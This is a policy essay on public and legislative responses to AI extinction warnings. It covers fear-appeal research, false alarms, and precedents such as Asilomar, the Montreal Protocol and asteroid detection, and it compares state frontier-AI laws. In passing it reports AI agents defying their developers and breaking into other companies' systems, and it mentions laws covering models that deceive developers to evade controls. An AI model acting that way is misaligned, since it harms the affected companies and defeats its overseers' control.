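Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would do in future. His warning revealed no hidden wrongdoing, and it gave officials sincere testimony about what insiders believe but hardly any new evidence that the belief is correct. His 2030 deadline doesn't test the belief either, because he wrote "could", and so he would not be proved wrong if everyone were still alive then.

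| | Statement on AI Risk | Pacing the Frontier | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Speakers | Researchers and heads of AI companies | More than 1,100 employees of rival companies | One researcher, then several colleagues |
| Danger | Human extinction | AI progress outrunning human control | Human extinction by 2030 |
| Request | Make the risk a global priority | Develop ways to slow AI if necessary | No clear one, according to critics |
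| Cost to speakers | Low for most | Low for most | A job and unvested shares |
| Stated test of being wrong | None | None | None |

More senior people than Coxon had said similar things but reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

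Lichtenberg suggests that timing explains much of the difference. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so many people already had a grievance against the industry. An availability cascade could then have spread the warning further. Cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the number of views is very weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

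### Which lawmakers responded

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted Congress to act urgently. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

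Some Republicans joined in. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, who had already co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, said that Congress could not ignore AI but that "we need AI to flourish". Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) also reports that Cruz was working on a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Less than three weeks later Cruz blocked Warner's bill, so senators who were frightened of AI still disagreed about what to do.

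Those who controlled the House timetable were less moved. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that Johnson warned against smothering innovation.

The same article describes a letter from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate AI systems. They wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger to computer systems. This suggests that Coxon's post gave them an opportunity to make an argument based on the incidents.

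People who reject a warning may still support investigating the risk. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because its members could study the subject so that others wouldn't have to.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

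Critics on both the left and right suspected a commercial motive. Writing on a conservative website, Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in a left-wing critique, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, that panic makes for bad policy and that the government could use existing laws. They suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. They also objected to Amodei's proposal to allow the largest companies to coordinate, which they saw as a step towards a cartel.

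President Trump found the same behaviour suspicious for the opposite reason. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the danger as a hoax. But people are usually more believable when they say something that could cost them money. Trump's objection also contradicts that of the critics on the left, because the same rule cannot both ruin the companies and protect them.

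Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. His OpenAI shares complicate this slightly. He could profit if frightening talk makes AI companies look powerful and raises their value, though he could lose money if it leads to strict regulation.

Officials who want to allow for self-interest in a company's warnings about AI will learn more from examining each policy it proposes than from guessing at its motives. Letting the biggest companies coordinate would benefit those companies, so officials should ask for strong outside evidence that it is needed. A request for independent inspectors is less likely to be a publicity stunt if the inspectors could stop the company's own releases. A company can profit from a true warning, so these incentives don't settle whether AI is dangerous.

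### Frightening people and giving them something to do

A fear appeal is a message that uses a threat to change people's behaviour. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the best-known theory of how fear appeals work, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people who think a threat is serious then consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

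In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined results on fear appeals from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective. It was 0.21 when the message did not, so frightening messages without a remedy were weaker but did not generally backfire.

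Other researchers are less convinced. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reviewed the very few experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had a remedy they believed in. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

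Fear alone is also a poor predictor of what someone will do next. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites two psychologists who point out that a frightened person might sell shares, check the weather forecast or run away.

Coxon's post described a threat vividly but, according to Forlini (2026), did not say what anyone should do about it. Pacing the Frontier made a specific request but described the threat in muted terms. The theory favours combining a vivid threat with a specific request. It also implies that the same message can affect readers differently, depending on what they can do about the threat. A frightened senator can call a hearing or write a bill, while most people who saw Coxon's post could do little more than contact a senator.

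None of these effect sizes applies directly to AI. In health campaigns, people usually protect themselves, by getting a vaccine or giving up smoking. Nobody can protect themselves individually from human extinction, so people have to believe that governments will cooperate, which may be harder than believing that a vaccine works.

### Dangers that are terrible but unlikely

The American risk communication consultant Peter Sandman has worked both to alarm people about pandemics and nuclear war and to calm them about chemical plants. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), he argues that people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely. They tend to focus on one or the other, and so do too much or too little.

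Their choice depends largely on what Sandman calls outrage, meaning how much a risk upsets them. He compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country, with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected number of deaths is the same, but people will tolerate only the first.

Extinction ought to cause enormous outrage on this account. Sandman gives five reasons why it often doesn't:

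- People find the idea unbearable and deny it.
- They think that nothing can be done, or nothing that they could do themselves.
- They don't feel responsible for preventing it.
- They treat a very small probability as zero, especially if the speaker reminds them of a stranger in the street with a sign about the end of the world.
- They dislike the remedy more than the danger.

During the Cold War, Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Many people agreed with him that the arms race might end in catastrophe but feared Soviet domination more. Officials who worry about AI but worry more about China are in a similar position. They need to hear how a slowdown could work without giving China the lead; more frightening descriptions of AI will not change their minds.

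Sandman argues that people who are torn tend to supply whichever half of the story the speaker leaves out. To make an ambivalent audience worry more, he therefore advises saying that the event is awful but very unlikely, so that the audience answers that it would still be awful. He calls this the risk communication seesaw. He bases it on his experience as a consultant, not on an experiment, and thinks it works only on people who are undecided. The advice also doesn't help a researcher like Hubinger, who believes the risk is above 10% and could not honestly call it very unlikely.

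Sandman's essay also warns about statistics. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the average person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car accident. The claim relied on a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which a British government review of the economics of climate change had assumed for a model, not estimated. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, a blogger traced the number to its source, and the group had to publish a correction. The group's main point, that extinction deserves more attention, did not depend on the number, but for a while people discussed the mistake instead.

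### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

*Nature*'s editors worried in 2023 that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the same complaint and argues that decades without any sign of self-improving or disobedient AI should make people more sceptical. In 2026, AI agents defied their developers' intentions and broke into other companies' systems, which has weakened the second argument but not the concern about distraction.

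Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present problems such as bias, or as beneficial. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

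This is good evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed supply of concern about AI. It doesn't show the same for a legislature, which has limited days to debate bills, or a foundation, which has a limited budget. A committee could spend a month on extinction risk and never reach discrimination in hiring, even if every member cared about both.

Other recent tests have dealt with narrower subjects, such as claims about AI's effect on the environment or stories about the reader's own future. None of these studies compared a mild text like Pacing the Frontier with a stark one like Coxon's, although anyone writing a warning has to choose between the two.

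### Briefing legislators in person

Private meetings let legislators question the person giving the warning. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, described briefing more than 70 members of the British Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She wrote that most of them knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

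That is a lot of support for a proposal that no disaster had prompted, and it suggests that many politicians had never heard the warning, rather than having rejected it. But the account comes from a campaign, which has an interest in describing its work as successful. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who don't reply, and ControlAI had no comparison group. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

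The anonymous Democrat who dismissed Coxon had heard extreme predictions in person too, and found them off-putting. A campaign could find out without much difficulty which reaction is more common by choosing at random which legislators on its list to approach first, then comparing the questions, speeches and votes of those it had briefed with those it had not yet reached.

### What happens after a false alarm

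In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as an example of AI companies raising false alarms.

A single false alarm should often make very little difference to how much people trust the person who raised it. Suppose an expert says there is a 10% chance of a disaster this year. A listener thinks it equally likely that the expert is right and that the expert is an alarmist and the true chance is 0.1%. If the year passes without a disaster, the probability that the expert was right becomes:

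(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

The listener's trust should fall only from 50% to 47%, because the expert had said all along that a disaster probably would not happen.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) describes an experiment in which some participants made reports about an uncertain outcome and others judged how well informed they were. The judges gave too much weight to whether a report turned out to be accurate. An expert who expects to be judged this way may keep quiet about a real but unlikely danger to protect their reputation.

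The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the 1990s and early 2000s were false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Hurricane false alarms seem to have less effect. After two storms threatened the Carolinas in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second.

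A warning that is later withdrawn can also leave people more afraid than they were before it. Colo and Pommey cite a study of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, which several European governments suspended in 2021 while they checked its safety. The governments soon resumed vaccinations, but distrust persisted despite this reassurance and spread to other vaccines.

Nobody knows which of these patterns AI will follow. People in an Oklahoma town hear many tornado warnings and learn within an hour whether each was right. After someone warns that AI could cause extinction by 2030, years pass in which nothing seems to happen, and if the warning is right, the public may not survive to put more trust in later ones.

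Weather research suggests that experts should include probabilities in their warnings. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt roads based on forecasts of freezing temperatures. Reducing false alarms improved trust only a little. People trusted the forecasts more, and made better decisions, when the forecasts included the probability of freezing. An AI expert who gives a probability and a date, and explains what an uneventful year would and would not prove, will at least be easier to judge fairly afterwards than one who says only that disaster is coming.

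## Rules adopted before any disaster

Governments sometimes act on a warning about something that has never happened. In the 1970s the United States restricted genetic engineering and spray cans before either had caused a known disaster. Later it paid astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and since 2025 three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI. Enough time has passed since the older cases to judge roughly what the precautions cost and whether they were worth it.

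### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists call DNA joined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg couldn't rule this out, and he postponed the experiment.

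By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a method simple enough for many laboratories to use, and more biologists began to worry. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere, in a letter in *Science*, to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and copying the DNA of animal viruses inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. It probably helped that Berg and his colleagues were giving up experiments of their own, in a field where the first to publish gets the credit.

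In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. They argued for three days. On the last evening, lawyers pointed out that an infected technician could sue them and their universities. The next day most of them agreed to let research resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, which meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

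The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to the sealed facilities that researchers use for deadly viruses, and banned a few experiments. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding. Private companies did not have to follow the rules, although hardly any worked in the field yet.

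Nobody has convincingly estimated how much time and money scientists lost to the restrictions on recombinant DNA research. Tumour virus researchers lost the most time because few laboratories met the strictest standards. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some experiments, later regretted signing it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

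The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979 as evidence came in. In 1977 a meeting of specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested a scenario close to the one Pollack feared by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

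Nobody has since traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. That absence is more informative than most because researchers went on to do vastly more experiments with fewer precautions. The fears about ordinary experiments were mostly wrong, and the 1976 rules were stricter than they needed to be. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the mistake did fairly little harm because the NIH could correct it without waiting for Congress.

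The historian Susan Wright makes a different criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that the scientists narrowed the problem to laboratory accidents. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. This made the question one of containment, on which scientists were the experts, so they could present themselves as the right people to answer it. In 1977 Congress had several bills before it to regulate the research, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that proposed an independent commission. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

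Wright correctly identifies what the meeting left out, and it was convenient for the biologists that the agency funding them also policed them. Still, a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement in three days. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to pause and then adopt sensible rules for accidents, but weaker evidence that they should decide alone which dangers the rules cover.

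### The ozone layer

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked what eventually happens to CFCs. Hardly anything near the ground destroys these gases, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the process and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops.

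Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but the evidence was better than Berg's. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and the British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. The size of the danger was much less certain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised this to about 16% in 1979, then cut it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. The falling estimates would have reassured a government that was waiting for better evidence, shortly before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

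Rowland and Molina campaigned for a ban, with support from environmental groups. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The ban cost manufacturers little because they could already use pumps, roll-on sticks or other gases. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial cleaning, and the government did not restrict those uses. By the mid-1980s, growth in those uses had brought world production back to about its 1974 level.

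The Option Space, the newsletter that proposed the five conditions for turning a warning shot into a treaty, writes that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years. That claim is fair for refrigerants and solvents, but it leaves out the aerosol ban, which came seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software had flagged such low readings as probable errors.

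None of the Academy's forecasts had included an ozone hole over Antarctica, and scientists disagreed about whether changes in the winds, the sun's activity or chlorine had caused it. On 16 September 1987, with that question still open, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Measurements from American research aircraft flying through the hole that month showed that ozone fell sharply where a chlorine compound was abundant. Scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

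The treaty therefore rested on the 1974 theory, not on a proven explanation of the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. They must still have been thinking about it, since newspapers had been printing pictures of it for more than a year. The hole probably added urgency to talks that already had a scientific basis.

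Some officials in the Reagan administration were opposed. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Option Space credits Secretary of State George Shultz with persuading the administration, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, with brokering the compromises between countries.

The position of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also mattered. The Option Space slightly overstates the case when it says the company had already developed profitable alternatives. In 1986 DuPont said it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty therefore helped create the substitutes that made it affordable. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and a worldwide limit would also bind its competitors. DuPont had also promised in a 1975 advertisement to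 stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard. In 1988 senators pressed the company to keep that promise. It refused at first, then announced that it would stop.

A US government estimate from the time put the treaty's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, spread over nearly two centuries and mostly from preventing skin cancer. Figures that far into the future are uncertain, but the benefits would have to be over 150 times too high for the costs to outweigh them. Cass Sunstein has pointed out that, on the same estimates, the United States would have come out well ahead even by acting alone. When a country can gain by acting alone, fear of falling behind another country is much less of an obstacle.

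The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer. It required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, but American officials estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85% just to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. However, the negotiators had designed the treaty so that it could be tightened. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and governments can vote for deeper cuts in gases already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to help them switch. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty removed much of the advantage of staying out.

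Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the replacement gases turned out to warm the climate, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too.

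### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is a metal that is rare on Earth but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico of the right size and age.

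In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison used craters on the Moon and surveys of asteroids to estimate that an impact large enough to kill perhaps a quarter of humanity happens about once every 500,000 years. With today's population of 8 billion, that averages 4,000 deaths a year (2 billion divided by 500,000), although in nearly every year impacts kill no one.

The first step in preventing an asteroid impact is to find the asteroids. Their paths are predictable, so astronomers who find one can usually calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Almost none will, and each harmless asteroid they find slightly reduces the uncertainty. In 1992 a NASA panel proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Congress did not fund it. Astronomers complained of a "giggle factor", meaning that politicians found the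 subject faintly ridiculous.

In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. The collision hardly changed anyone's estimate of the danger to the Earth, but people had now watched an impact happen. That same month, a House committee told NASA to plan a search for objects that could hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal around 2010.

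A 2005 law, named after the congressman George Brown, required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Congress did not provide enough money, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. NASA's annual spending on the problem did rise, from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it beforehand, and about 1,500 people needed medical help, mostly for cuts from broken glass. By 2014 annual spending had doubled to about $40 million, and it has since passed $100 million.

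In September 2022 NASA tested a way to push an asteroid off course. Its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. The minimum for success was 73 seconds. The mission cost about $325 million.

Astronomers had to explain a real alert in early 2025. The previous December, they had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide. By 18 February they put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week they had lowered the figure to close to zero.

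The rise and sudden fall were normal for such estimates, though they looked like a blunder. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though the asteroid will probably miss. When another observation shortens the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers had agreed in advance to issue an international notice when the chance passed 1%, so no official had to decide whether to alarm the public.

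Asteroid defence faced few obstacles. The danger was calculable, and the first step cost less than a fighter jet. No company loses money when NASA looks for asteroids, and astronomers were glad to have the telescopes. Even so, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. This is a good reason to be careful with deflection, but it isn't an objection to searching for asteroids.

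### California's two AI bills

The people who wrote state AI laws feared that a frontier model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a devastating cyberattack or escape human control. None of this had killed large numbers of people. Their evidence came from expert judgement and the developers' own tests. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote both of California's bills, said those tests showed "concerning capability jumps".

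His first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and a new state board would have helped update the definitions.

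If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

The legislature passed the bill comfortably, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation.

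In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

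A year later Newsom signed SB 53, though both objections apply to it too. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also doesn't distinguish risky uses from ordinary ones. The veto message therefore doesn't explain very well why one bill failed and the other passed.

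The bigger change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in what the state could do to a company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects some employees who report dangers. It does not forbid the release of any model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Senator Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

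### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee the law.

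Illinois went further with SB 315, which its House passed unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

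| | SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025, then amended | Signed, July 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Removed | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Removed | Removed | Yes, from 2028 |
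| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | 2027 | Partly in January 2027 |

The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the federal government generally needs an act of Congress, not just a presidential order, to override them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Pritzker said he would have preferred a federal law and blamed its absence on politicians "captive to special interests" (Daily Herald). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

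### Why disclosure passed where liability failed

The disclosure rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law, required little that companies weren't already promising. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety plans, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of SB 53 turns existing practice into law. A company that already publishes a safety plan benefits when its rivals must publish one too.

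That helped divide the opposition. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI said it was pleased with the direction. Trade groups that include some of these companies still asked Newsom to veto the bill, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the law could squeeze out start-ups. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois audit bill while trade groups opposed it.

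Disclosure rules also don't require anyone to settle how dangerous AI is. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a model posed an "unreasonable" risk of a harm that had never occurred, and a company would have had to guess the answer before releasing the model. Under SB 53, the attorney general mainly has to show that a company failed to publish a document, made a misleading statement or broke its own plan. Newsom could also defend SB 53 by pointing to the report he had commissioned from Bommasani and colleagues.

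The legislatures of California and New York both passed bans on releasing dangerous models, but the governors refused them, so legislators were not the main obstacle. Governors may worry more than legislators about the whole state's economy. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Time may also matter, since AI improved a good deal between the veto and the later laws. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

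Disclosure may simply have passed because it does less. California's legislature weakened SB 53 repeatedly in its last weeks. The July draft would have made companies report the theft of a model's weights if it created a safety risk, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Legislators also cut the top fine from $10 million and removed outside audits. No one in the state capitol would tell the San Francisco Public Press who had asked for the changes.

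California's law has gaps. On a plain reading, it might not count a breach like the one at Hugging Face as a reportable incident, because the breach caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions at length.

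Checking compliance is hard too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits address this directly, if auditors can find people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the industry for work. California has since created an official designation for independent evaluators, but no developer has to use a designated evaluator, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

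Even so, disclosure can lead to stricter rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, calls it "evidence-generating policy", much like the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that published plans could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, so some of the liability that Newsom vetoed may return through ordinary lawsuits. It is too early to say what the laws have achieved or cost. California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027, when its technology department must also recommend whether to change the definitions.

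### Conditions that helped, and a case they don't explain

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table also includes pandemic preparation before 2020, when most governments did far less than experts advised.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Asteroids | State AI laws | Pandemics before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable signal | Weak at first, then laboratory tests | Yes, chemistry and later ozone readings | Yes, orbits and craters | Weak, mostly developers' tests | Yes, repeated outbreaks |
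| Affordable remedy | Yes, containment | Yes for sprays, later for the rest | Yes, telescopes | Yes for disclosure, unclear for control | Yes, compared with the losses |
| Weak opposition | Yes, researchers asked for the rules | Only after 1986 | Yes | Only to disclosure | Yes |
| Adjustable rule | Yes, loosened | Yes, tightened | Yes, goals revised | Partly, yearly reviews but new laws needed | Yes |
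| Trusted body | NIH, though it also funded the work | UN environment programme and expert panels | NASA | New or inexperienced offices | World Health Organization, with doubts |

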